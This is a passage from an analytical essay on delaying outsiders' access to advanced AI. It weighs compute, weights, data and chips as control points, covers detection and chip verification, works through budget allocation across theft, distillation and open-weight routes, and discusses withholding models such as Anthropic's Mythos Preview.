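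| Compute | Partly: every model runs on chips, but perhaps somebody else's | Partly: older chips and better algorithms can fill some of the gap | Partly: large data centres stand out, small clusters don't | Partly: few firms make the best chips, but smugglers supply some | Partly: a given capability needs fewer chips each year |
| Weights | Partly: every route uses some weights, but rarely one particular file | No, once an adequate substitute exists | No: a copy leaves the original in place | Yes, until somebody steals or publishes them | For some weights, yes; for one particular file, no |
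| Algorithms | No: a finished model runs without the training methods | Partly: other researchers can rediscover them | No: they give no outward sign | Rarely: many fit in a conversation | Rarely: better methods replace them |
| Data | No: a finished model runs without its training data | Partly: other text or another model's answers may do | No: it looks like any other collection of files | Partly: owners can guard private data, but much text is public | Partly: training needs data, but the useful kinds change |
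| Skilled staff | Partly: training a frontier model takes many, running one takes few | Partly: new experts need years to learn | Partly: people publish and change jobs, but skill is hard to measure | Rarely: people can move, and free countries limit such controls | Unclear: AI may take over some of their work |
| Electricity | Partly: every chip needs it, but a small cluster needs little | No: many sources can supply it | Partly: a large load shows, but its purpose doesn't | At home, mostly; abroad, hardly at all | Partly: the amount falls with the number of chips |

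The verdicts in the table are judgements, and several depend on what the outsider wants. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties they assess. The table rates it lower because it also counts outsiders who never train a model. The two roughly agree on most other inputs. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms low for both detection and exclusion, and trained models low for detection but high for the concentration of suppliers.

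They don't rate electricity, another possible bottleneck because every chip needs it. By their figures, a standard unit of eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips would draw over 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. But at the same rate, a 64-chip cluster, the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, would draw only about 82 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out in a factory or a large office building. A government can also refuse a data centre a grid connection at home, but not in a rival country.

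A company can keep an algorithm secret for a while, but algorithms are especially hard to withhold once they are public. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s.

### The argument against a single bottleneck

AI Frontiers compares the control of nuclear materials to an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and the article contends that AI has no such input. Spelled out for an outsider who can choose among routes, the argument runs as follows:

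1. A single bottleneck would have to lie on every route to effective access.
2. The routes need different things. Someone who downloads a model needs no training data, someone who trains one needs nobody else's file, and someone who buys access through a reseller needs no chips of their own.
3. All the routes do require a set of adequate weights and some chips to run them, whoever owns the chips.
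4. A defender controls only particular files and some of the world's chips, so outsiders can turn to others.
5. The number of chips needed for any given capability keeps falling.

If all this is right, no input lets a defender block every route, or even watch every route.

The claim that outsiders can turn to other chips is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how many chips they need. A person with 50 questions a day can rent a few seconds of computing time from almost anyone. The operator of 5,000 agents in the earlier example needs 640 chips, and a developer training a frontier model needs tens of thousands or more. The claim therefore refutes the idea that one input could cover every outsider, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that chips could cover the largest ones.

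### The case for compute

Chips are physical objects that a government can count. A chip that is busy with one customer's job is unavailable to others, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same algorithm or weights file. The owner of a data centre can also cut off a hacker as soon as it notices them using its chips, but a developer can't get a stolen file back.

Few firms make the best chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Measured by number of suppliers, the chip supply chain is a narrower bottleneck than the nuclear one, because each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

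*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this comparison, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify the disposal of old chips to prevent covert resale.

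Chips are only one part of their plan for nonproliferation. They also propose protecting weights and research secrets, and making it harder for outsiders to misuse the models they can access, for instance by checking customers' identities. They suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology. Their plan therefore doesn't treat chips as a bottleneck that makes other defences unnecessary.

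It is also aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting weights from the most capable states is implausible, and that an AI industry that tried would lose much of its foreign talent. They hope China will guard its own chips out of self-interest, as Russia guards its fissile material. A terrorist group without a chip industry or a large intelligence service has fewer ways round the controls than China does, so the comparison with uranium works best for the actors they have in mind.

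The evidence cited for compute's importance is a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Even a correlation that high leaves room for error about any one model. If the models were spread evenly over a 100,000-fold range of compute, a 95% correlation would allow a typical model to perform as though it had three times its actual compute, or a third of it. A factor of three is about a year of algorithmic progress at the rate estimated for language models. Chip counts are therefore enough to distinguish a frontier developer from a small company, but not to predict within a few months when a rival will gain its next capability.

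### Efficiency, published weights and scattered use

Outsiders can make up for some missing chips by using the ones they have more efficiently. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) cite two Chinese models, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, and say their developers used only chips that complied with export controls. The DeepSeek example is doubtful, since a congressional committee concluded that the company had used restricted chips.

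Their other examples involve systems that never needed many chips. They report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. These cases show that limits on frontier compute can't prevent every military use of AI. They provide less evidence about whether an outsider could run a whole cyberattack, or carry out research, without a much larger model.

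Published weights are a more serious problem for a compute bottleneck, because they let everyone skip training, the most expensive stage. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit who trains the most advanced models, but think it is nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading after its release. An outsider who waits for a published model needs only the chips to run it.

Those chips can be in many places. The 5,000 agents need ten 64-chip clusters. If each cluster were in a separate building, each building would draw about 82 kilowatts. Training is harder to spread out because the chips must exchange large amounts of data, but Sastry and colleagues warn that large projects would be harder to detect if developers learned to train across many sites.

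Restricting access through a bottleneck also depends on a government's willingness to keep enforcing controls. The US government issued a worldwide framework for controlling chips and model weights in January 2025, and within four months announced that it would withdraw the framework. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the rules were meant to prevent, which they argue lets officials bargain over chip limits as a trade matter. AI Frontiers also expects the suppliers' dominance to fade.

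For a defender who wants to delay access, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sastry and colleagues expect efficiency gains to erode controls on compute, and say the controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up. Neither claims that controlling chips would limit AI as fully as controlling fissile material limits nuclear weapons.

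### What a defender can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for analysts to watch individually. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily reveal undeclared ones. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious because an owner might build one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer.

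Analysts can tell little about a data centre's work from outside, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. Suppose analysts watch 200 large data centres, two of which are secretly training a model. Some outside sign, such as unusually steady power use, appears at 90% of centres doing secret training but also at 10% of the others. The analysts would flag about 22 centres, only about two of which would be training a model, and they would need to see inside to know which ones.

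Outsiders can't see better algorithms. If a developer's training methods become three times as efficient in a year, it can use the same chips, buildings and electricity to train a model that would have needed three times as many chips the year before. An analyst who counted only its chips would miss this progress.

A copied file is harder still to detect from outside. Nuclear inspectors can discover a theft because the remaining material no longer matches the accounts. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was. The developer may find traces of the copying on its own network, but another government probably won't.

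An AI project also doesn't have to end with an event that others can detect. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the first superintelligent AI, one that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would probably not produce a similar signal. Even in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence until they saw more intelligence. People might take far longer to agree that an AI system had crossed a threshold they had never clearly defined.

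Less ambitious capabilities are also hard to detect, but commercial developers often reveal theirs by announcing models and publishing test results to attract customers. Thefts and government programmes have no customers to attract, so they are likely to be the quietest projects.

The other main argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Poor visibility is a particular problem for this strategy, because a state would have to recognise such a project before it succeeded. The Modern War Institute essay expresses doubt that either side would have good enough intelligence to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections partly to make up for the limits of spying.

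### Checking chips and their work

Several proposals would give a defender more to go on than satellite pictures.

| Proposal | What it could show | What it would miss | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip records and inspections | Who should have each chip, and whether it is there | What the chip is doing | Export licences and spot checks are in use |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | A remote user in another country | Nvidia requires tracking software at some cloud companies; Congress had not passed a wider requirement by early December |
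| Periodic authorisation, without which a chip stops working | Whether the owner still has permission | Misuse by an owner who has permission | A proposal that relies on security features with known gaps |
| Usage reports from cloud companies | How many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are linked | The purpose of the work; data centres that don't report | US export rules require checks on customers more than on their work |
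| AI systems as inspectors | Whether a site is training a forbidden model, without revealing its code | Sites that refuse inspection | Hendrycks and colleagues called the idea speculative in 2025 |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because light covers only 600 kilometres in that time and the message has to go there and back. Repeating the check from several places narrows the area. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

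Nvidia's requirement shows that some companies can use location software in ordinary business, but there is little public evidence on how well it works when a customer tries to fake a chip's location. A location check also has to verify which chip is responding, so that another machine can't respond in its place. This is hard to guarantee if someone can tamper with the chip.

Hendrycks and colleagues want such features, alongside export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and they don't expect perfect security. They think software updates could add some features to existing chips, but stronger protection would require new chips. If owners replaced a quarter of the remaining original chips each year, 42% of the original stock would still be in use after three years.

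States could also notify each other before large training runs. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres. A state could leave out a project, but other governments could compare its declarations with the data centres they can see. Notification would not reveal a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

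### Acting without knowing the route

A defender who sees no sign of progress may still be too late. In the earlier example with three routes, suppose the defender would always notice an open-weight release, but would notice only half of successful distillations and a fifth of successful thefts. (These detection rates are invented too.)

At the start of the year, the outsider has an 83% chance of gaining access within 12 months. If the year passes without any sign of access, the chance that the outsider already has it is still 41%. Most of the drop comes from knowing that nobody has published an adequate model, which alone would reduce the chance to 55%. Hearing nothing about theft or distillation reduces it further to 41%.

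The defender therefore can't wait for a clear signal before preparing for the outsider to have the capability, and may have to choose its measures without knowing which route the outsider has taken. This makes measures that slow several routes, such as chip controls or stricter checks on customers, more valuable, because they may work even if the defender guesses the wrong route.

None of these measures acts on a perfect bottleneck, but they can act on useful control points, where a defender can delay a particular outsider long enough to matter. Chips are a useful control point against someone who wants to run thousands of agents and has no data centre. Protecting weights can delay outsiders while a developer is well ahead of its rivals and keeps its best model to itself, but for most purposes it stops doing so when somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model. Controlling customer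 accounts can delay a distiller who can't easily replace them.

To find out where chips are a control point, a defender needs to know how much computing power each dangerous task requires. Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do, covering small specialised systems as well as large models, to guide revisions to export limits. If a small model on a cheap processor already passed a test, chip controls could no longer delay that capability. If only a very large model using hundreds of chips passed, the controls might still be worth keeping even though smugglers get round some of them.

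## Dividing effort among routes and stages

A defender with several control points has to decide how much to spend on each. The basic rule, from economics, is to spend each additional unit of money where it delays effective access the most, until another unit would add the same delay everywhere. Before that point, moving money from a control point where it adds less delay to one where it adds more lengthens the total delay at no extra cost.

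In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) derives a similar condition for a government that protects several targets from terrorists. At the best allocation, an extra dollar would reduce expected losses by the same amount at every defended target. Some targets may get nothing, because even the first dollar would do more good elsewhere.

### What an extra day is worth

Delaying one task by a day rarely delays effective access by a full day. When stages must be completed in sequence, a day added to any stage lengthens the route, so the defender should add delay where each day takes the least effort. When there are alternative routes, added delay matters only on the route that would otherwise be fastest. When prerequisites can be completed in parallel, it matters only on the one that would otherwise be finished last.

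When durations are uncertain, the defender can multiply the time added to a route by the chance that this route would have given access first. In the earlier three-route example, with invented rates of 0.3 a year for theft, 0.5 for distillation and 1.0 for an open-weight release, those chances are 17%, 28% and 56%. Delaying one route by 18 days therefore postpones expected access by about three days for theft, five for distillation and ten for the open-weight release.

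Suppose a thief pursues two prerequisites in parallel, copying a file and getting chips. The file takes three months on average and the chips take six, and each has a constant daily chance of success. The chips come last two times in three, so a three-day delay to the chips adds about two days to the expected wait, while the same delay to the file adds about one. If both durations were certain, a three-day delay to the file would add nothing, because the chips would still come last.

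Cost can reverse the order of priority. Suppose the cheapest way to slow theft by a month costs $1 million and delays expected access by about five days. The cheapest way to slow distillation by a month costs $2 million and delays expected access by about eight days, or four days per million dollars. The laboratory should then spend its next million on slowing theft, even though theft is the slower route.

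### One unit of effort, three routes

Suppose now that effort costs the same on every route, and that each unit divides a route's rate by e, or about 2.7. The gain from a little more effort on route i is then proportional to

λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)²

The denominator is the same for every route, so the defender should always work on the route with the highest remaining rate. The table shows several ways to spend one unit of effort.

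| Use of one unit | Theft rate | Distillation rate | Open-weight rate | Expected time to access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effort | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.7 months |
| All on theft | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 7.5 months |
| Equal split | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 9.3 months |
| In proportion to the rates | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 9.9 months |
| All on the open-weight route | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 10.3 months |
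| Best split | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 10.4 months |

The defender does best by first spending 0.69 units on the open-weight route, which lowers its rate to 0.5, and then dividing the rest of the budget equally between that route and distillation. The defender spends nothing on preventing theft, because theft's rate is still the lowest of the three. Spending on it would begin only with a budget above about 1.7 units.

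A laboratory usually can't affect what its rivals publish. With one unit of effort, its best split is then 0.76 on distillation and 0.24 on theft, which gives an expected time to unauthorised access of 8.2 months. Two units raise this to 9.3 months, three to 10.2 and five to 11.3. No amount of effort can raise it past 12 months, because the open-weight release alone would arrive after 12 months on average.

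The same thing happens when the times are fixed. The laboratory in the opening example faced distillation in 9 months, a break-in in 12, a recruited engineer in 15 and an open-weight release in 18. Suppose each unit of money adds a month to any one of the routes it controls. The first three months of delay cost one unit each. After that, distillation and a break-in would take equally long, so each further month costs two units because the laboratory has to slow both. From month 15 it has to slow the recruited engineer too, and each month costs three. At month 18 further spending is useless, because the laboratory doesn't control the open-weight release. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, credits Fulkerson and Harding (1977) with the general result that a defender who can divide its budget finely does best by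 making a group of the shortest paths equally long.

Equalising gains determines how to divide a budget, but not how large it should be. In the three-route example, a sixth unit would gain the laboratory about eight days, which may not be worth the price. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this choice for a company that deploys AI. In the model, the best level of defence depends on one number that combines the AI's capability with the size of the loss from a breach. If that number is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing on AI-specific defence, because even the first dollar costs more than it saves. Above 1, the amount to spend per unit of AI deployed is the square root of the number, with one then subtracted. This gives one unit of defence when the number is 4 and two when it is 9.

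### Judging a plan after the outsider responds

So far the rates have depended only on the defender's choices, but real attackers respond by switching routes. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe what happened when British banks began to ask for a PIN instead of a signature. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose steeply. The banks hadn't foreseen how quickly the fraudsters would switch.

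Suppose the outsider has one team, which can work on either theft or distillation but not both, while the open-weight release comes at a rate of 1.0 a year regardless. The team starts on distillation, and expected access is 8.0 months away. If the laboratory spends its whole unit on defending against distillation, the team moves to theft and expected access is 9.2 months away, rather than the 10.1 it would be if the team stayed on distillation. The laboratory does better to spend 0.24 units on defending against theft, even though nobody is using that route, and 0.76 on defending against distillation. This split makes the two routes equally attractive to the team and gives 9.7 months whichever it chooses.

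Plan interdiction games account for this response. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) models the attacker as a planner that starts with certain tools and access and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest payoff after costs. The defender moves first, choosing measures that each remove some of the available actions. The attacker then makes the best plan it can from the remaining actions. Brown and colleagues' weapons-project model has the same order of moves, but it fixes the opponent's goal and the order of its tasks in advance. In a plan interdiction game, the attacker can switch goals or put together a sequence that nobody had listed.

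Letchford and Vorobeychik's program finds the best set of measures in much the same way as Brown and colleagues' program. It keeps improving the defence against the attacker's replies found so far, until it finds no better reply. A simpler method adds measures in steps, each time blocking the goal that gives the defender the largest marginal gain and then recalculating the attacker's plan. On 20 test problems with between 46 and 490 possible actions, the simpler method came close to the best result. The problems came from a planning competition, not real networks, and the score measured the defender's losses and costs rather than delay.

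The best defence often leaves something open on purpose. In an example from Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018), the defender lets the attacker reach a low-value target because blocking every possibility would cost more than the attack would. Bier shows that a defender may even do better with weaker protection when stronger protection is free, if the stronger protection would send attackers to something more valuable. For example, a laboratory that made distillation nearly impossible might push a capable rival into stealing the weights, which would give the rival the exact model instead of an approximate copy.

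Not every route responds like this. A rival usually publishes a model for its own reasons, and the date doesn't depend on how well another laboratory guards its servers. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defence against chance with defence against a strategic opponent. The best policy against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, whereas the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. For AI, this is a reason to treat open-weight releases much like chance events, and to even out the risk across the routes that one opponent can choose between.

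Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who divides money between finding flaws and ending intrusions. They also count the gain from each only after the attacker has adjusted its effort. In their model, a defender whose existing measures already deter the attack gains nothing by adding more.

### Measures that slow several routes at once

A measure that applies to several routes can be the best use of effort even if other measures are more effective on each route. Suppose one unit of effort on a shared measure, such as restricting an outsider's access to chips, has half the usual effect but applies to all three routes. It cuts each route's rate by 39%, and the expected time to access is 11.0 months, compared with 10.4 months for the best split of effort among single-route measures.

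The advantage depends on how many routes the measure covers. If it slows only theft and distillation, it gives 8.1 months of delay, slightly less than the 8.2 from spending on the two separately. The advantage also depends on the outsider, since chip controls don't slow someone who already has enough chips.

Sometimes no single measure covers every route. Yeh describes a small network with two equally short routes that share no intermediate point. Closing a point on one route leaves the other as short as before, so the defender gains nothing until it acts on both. A defender who tests measures one at a time would see no benefit from either and might reject both.

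Vorobeychik and Pritchard found something similar in a simulated company network of 100 computers, where an attacker tried to steal a file. One policy stopped gateway machines from opening connections outside their own group, and another stopped servers from connecting to other machines. Neither did much alone, but together they cut the chance of a successful theft by an average of 15 percentage points. The rule of putting effort where the next unit helps most therefore has to cover combinations of measures as well as single ones, for the same reason that disrupting two of Wu and colleagues' delay groups together can do more than the two separate effects added up.

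Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, draws the same distinction for counterterrorism, between guarding separate sites and spending on border defence or intelligence that protects all of them. Bier thinks that hardening individual targets becomes hopeless as their number grows, and that raising the attacker's costs in general may work better. A laboratory has few enough servers to guard each one, but for a government concerned about every cluster of chips in the world, guarding each one is much closer to hopeless.

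### Hedging, up to a point

Another reason to spread effort is that defenders need some protection on the other routes unless they are sure which one is quickest. Bier's main complaint about earlier models is that they left out this uncertainty and put all defensive effort into the few targets that looked most vulnerable or valuable.

Böhme and Moore find that uncertainty justifies hedging only up to a point. In their model, a defender protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender that has one chance to invest and knows what each attack costs the attacker buys 11 defences. It buys 12 if it is moderately uncertain about the attacker's costs, but none if it is highly uncertain, because it can't tell which defences would be useful.

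A defender that can invest in stages gets a better return on its security spending. With moderate uncertainty, it buys nine defences, waits to see where attacks succeed, and repairs those places. Its return rises from 31% to 53%, although it suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. This approach suits customer accounts, where a laboratory that loses some answers to a distiller can tighten its checks the next week. It suits weights badly, because each attack in the model destroys 2.5% of the asset's value, whereas one theft of the weights permanently ends the developer's control of them.

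### Different outsiders, different plans

Opportunists take whatever is easiest, so basic security at the laboratory stops most of their thefts, and they lack the chips and staff to distil a frontier model. Nearly all the remaining delay comes from developers withholding their weights. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an opportunist with almost no other source gains nearly the full benefit of a release, so for delaying this group, the decision whether to publish matters far more than additional server security.

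A criminal group can buy stolen accounts, and it can run a published model if it can find the hardware. Customer checks at both AI and cloud companies would probably delay such a group the most. Two or three independent layers of security around the weights would stop it, so building eight would add little against it.

Checks on small cloud customers add almost no delay against a state with its own data centres. Theft protection matters much more, at least while the model is well ahead of anything the state's companies can build or download. If the theft rate in the example were 0.9 a year instead of 0.3, the laboratory should put 79% of its unit of effort into theft protection rather than 24%. If the rate were 0.1, which is plausible for a weaker attacker, it should put no effort into theft protection.

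A laboratory must defend against all of these actors with one budget. Letchford and Vorobeychik assign each type of attacker a probability and choose the measures that do best on average. They tested up to nine types on four problems. On three of the problems, a defender who lumped all the types together did nearly as well as one who distinguished between them. That is encouraging, but their types differed only in the capabilities they started with. An opportunist and a foreign intelligence service differ much more, including in the harm each could do.

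### Who acts, and who pays

The laboratory, the cloud provider and the government each control only some of the routes. Each will tend to spend on the routes it can see and ignore the effect on the other routes.

Suppose two laboratories offer equally good models, and a distiller can use either. If one laboratory puts a whole unit of effort into account checks, its distillation rate falls from 0.5 to 0.18 a year. The distiller then moves to the other laboratory, where the rate is still 0.5, so the checks add no delay. If each laboratory instead puts in half a unit, the total effort is the same, but the rate is 0.30 wherever the distiller goes.

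Bier shows that separate defenders can also spend too much. Each has an incentive to be a harder target than its neighbour, so they compete, and much of the money only shifts the attack from one defender to another. Where one defender's measures protect others, as when clean computers stop a virus from spreading, defenders spend too little because each waits for someone else to pay. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games* (2015) models such cases with several defenders who have separate budgets and each try to lengthen their own adversary's shortest path through a shared network. The length of a link can depend on what all the defenders do, so one defender's spending on a link may also protect the others.

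Those who benefit from a defence should pay for it. Bier imagines a technology that makes very tall buildings invulnerable. If terrorists switch to slightly shorter buildings, the owners of the tall ones gain but the public hardly does, so the owners should pay. If the attackers care about only a few famous buildings, protecting those may end the threat, so public money makes sense. The entries in the table are judgements that apply this reasoning to AI.

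| Measure | Who can carry it out | Who should pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting weights from criminals and insiders | The laboratory, and any cloud provider with a copy | The laboratory, because it is guarding its own product |
| Protecting weights from leading states | The laboratory, with government help on sites, vetting and intelligence | Both, because much of the benefit goes to the country |
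| Checks on customers' accounts | Laboratories and resellers | Laboratories, under a common minimum so that distillers don't just move |
| Checks on who rents chips | Cloud providers | Cloud providers and their customers, under one rule for all competitors |
| Chip licences and enforcement | Government | Taxpayers, though chip makers also lose sales |
| Delaying an open-weight release | The publisher | The publisher, unless a government asks for the delay |

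Bier notes that firms may lobby for protection they wouldn't buy themselves, so governments need a test for when to fund a private company's security. A useful test is whether the measure delays outsiders' access to the capability from any source, or only to that company's copy.

Government measures can also make a laboratory's spending more productive. In the example, one unit of laboratory spending on theft and distillation adds 1.5 months. If a government has already cut all three rates by 39%, the same unit adds 2.5 months, because the cut makes every expected time about 65% longer. The laboratory's ceiling also rises, from 12 months to nearly 20. A laboratory close to its ceiling may gain more from persuading a government to act than from another year of its own security budget.

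### If nobody knows the rates

All these calculations use numbers that no defender has. A critic could say that precise arithmetic on invented rates is worse than none, because it makes a guess look more reliable than it is.

Sensitivity analysis partly addresses uncertainty about the theft rate. The laboratory tries several theft rates and looks for a plan that performs acceptably at all of them. The table shows the expected months to access, with distillation kept at 0.5 and the open-weight release at 1.0.

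| Use of one unit | Theft rate 0.1 | Theft rate 0.3 | Theft rate 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on distillation | 9.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 76% distillation, 24% theft | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Half and half | 8.8 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Best plan for that rate | 9.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Across a ninefold range of theft rates, the 76–24 split gives at most about two weeks less delay than the best plan, while putting all defensive effort into distillation can give nearly a month less. The laboratory can therefore choose sensibly without knowing the theft rate, although it still can't say how long the delay will be. It also can't use this method to find a route it left out, or a common cause that would speed up all the routes.

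Others would require everyone to meet a minimum standard instead of optimising. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, which simulates 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers using published data on ransoms and recovery costs. When every company had to spend at least 2% of its resources on security each round, about twice the real-world average, the companies were better off than when each chose the spending that was best for itself. They did worse when choosing for themselves because they coordinated poorly, not because they made poor decisions. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

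The 2% figure doesn't apply to states that want a frontier model, because they have only a handful of laboratories to consider, whereas ransomware groups choose among thousands of similar victims. The coordination problem still applies, at least for distillers who can switch between suppliers. A minimum standard is also easier to check than a claim to have found the best allocation, and it closes the kind of neglected gap that RAND warns extra spending elsewhere can't offset.

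A defender can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum effort for each route and dividing the rest by marginal gain. Suppose the defender can influence all three routes and must spend at least a fifth of a unit on each. Access is then expected after 10.0 months, about 12 days sooner than the 10.4 months expected without the minimum. If the theft rate turns out to be three times the estimate, the minimum instead delays access by about eight days.

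## Whom delay helps, and what it costs

Even a well-divided budget is wasted if the delay it buys is worth nothing. The argument for paying for delay has four premises:

1. People who would do harm need access to the capability.
2. The delay falls mainly on them, rather than on those who would defend against them.
3. Defenders can use the time to make the capability less dangerous.
4. They will use it.

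Each premise can be true for one group or capability but not another. Most of the evidence comes from software security, where developers have held models back and published some results. Extra time may help defenders less in fields with no equivalent of a software patch.

### Does harm need access?

Criminals broke into computers before AI could help them, so withholding a model prevents only the harm that the model would make easier. The main test so far is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic accepted that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of software flaws, but said they might miss the most sophisticated ones and were less effective at turning flaws into attacks.

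In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He could be right, and Mythos could still be better at exploiting them, as Anthropic claims. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. If the model's advantage is in exploitation, withholding it mainly slows people who know of plenty of flaws but lack the skill to use them.

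Attackers already have far more flaws than they use. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued by mid-November were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by a security company, counts two exploited flaws among 442 credited to Anthropic. Holding the model back may still have been necessary, because defenders may have repaired some flaws in time and a model that automates exploitation could let attackers use many more.

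### Who waits longer?

A restricted model is also unavailable to most defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares how quickly each group finds an adequate substitute. In its illustrative example, sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of 0.95 a year, and ordinary defenders, such as small organisations and volunteer programmers, at a rate of 0.70. At those rates, the average wait is about 12.6 months for an adversary and 17.1 months for a defender.

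Releasing a model immediately adds to an actor's access only to the extent that the actor would otherwise still have lacked a substitute. The table applies the earlier constant-rate formula to one year of restriction.

| Actor | Rate per year | Has a substitute after a year of restriction | Access added by immediate release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary defender | 0.70 | 50% | 50 percentage points |
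| Sophisticated adversary | 0.95 | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Opportunist | Close to 0 | Almost never | Nearly 100 percentage points |

With these rates, restriction favours sophisticated adversaries over ordinary defenders. This result depends entirely on which group finds substitutes faster. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, a release would add 3.7 times as much access for adversaries as for defenders.

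Access is also worth more to some actors than to others. If an adversary got 1.3 times as much use out of the model as a defender, then at the rates in the table the adversary would gain slightly more from a release within the year. Even if restriction does nothing to stop states, it may still be worthwhile because it hinders opportunists.

### Four ways to release a model

The paper then compares four release policies. For each, it subtracts the harm from the benefits of access, giving later years less weight. Harm grows at an increasing rate as the adversaries' lead over defenders widens, and misuse by opportunists adds to it. Publishing the weights also incurs a one-off penalty, because nobody can recall them.

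The computer calculations cover 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs, and then repeat the exercise with wider ranges for all of them. The table shows how often each policy came out best. (The wide-range figure for the defender-first window is what the other three leave.)

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
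| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access through the developer | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Skilled users can remove the default safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual misuse, so the model usually ranks open weights with safeguards above open weights without them.

The percentages count points in ranges that the analyst chose, so they are not probabilities, and widening the ranges nearly doubles the share for controlled access. The defender-first window was best in 642 cases, but in 118 of them it beat the next policy by less than 0.01 on the paper's welfare scale, compared with a typical margin of 0.23.

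Whether controlled access is best depends less on how quickly adversaries find substitutes than on opportunistic misuse and the assumed benefits of wider access. Controlled access is best in 25% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for adversaries' speed and 13% in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38% in the highest, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access increase. People who agree about how quickly adversaries find substitutes can therefore still disagree about release.

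At the paper's baseline values, the defender-first window narrowly beats immediate open weights with safeguards, and the best window lasts 1.72 years. The paper warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

### Can defenders finish first?

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before the window closes and before the adversary finds a substitute. Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which the adversary finds a substitute, and t the length of the window in years.

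The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval du at time u is m × e^(−mu) × du. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives

P = m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The rest of the expression is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. With m = 2, s = 0.95 and a one-year window, the defenders finish first 64% of the time.

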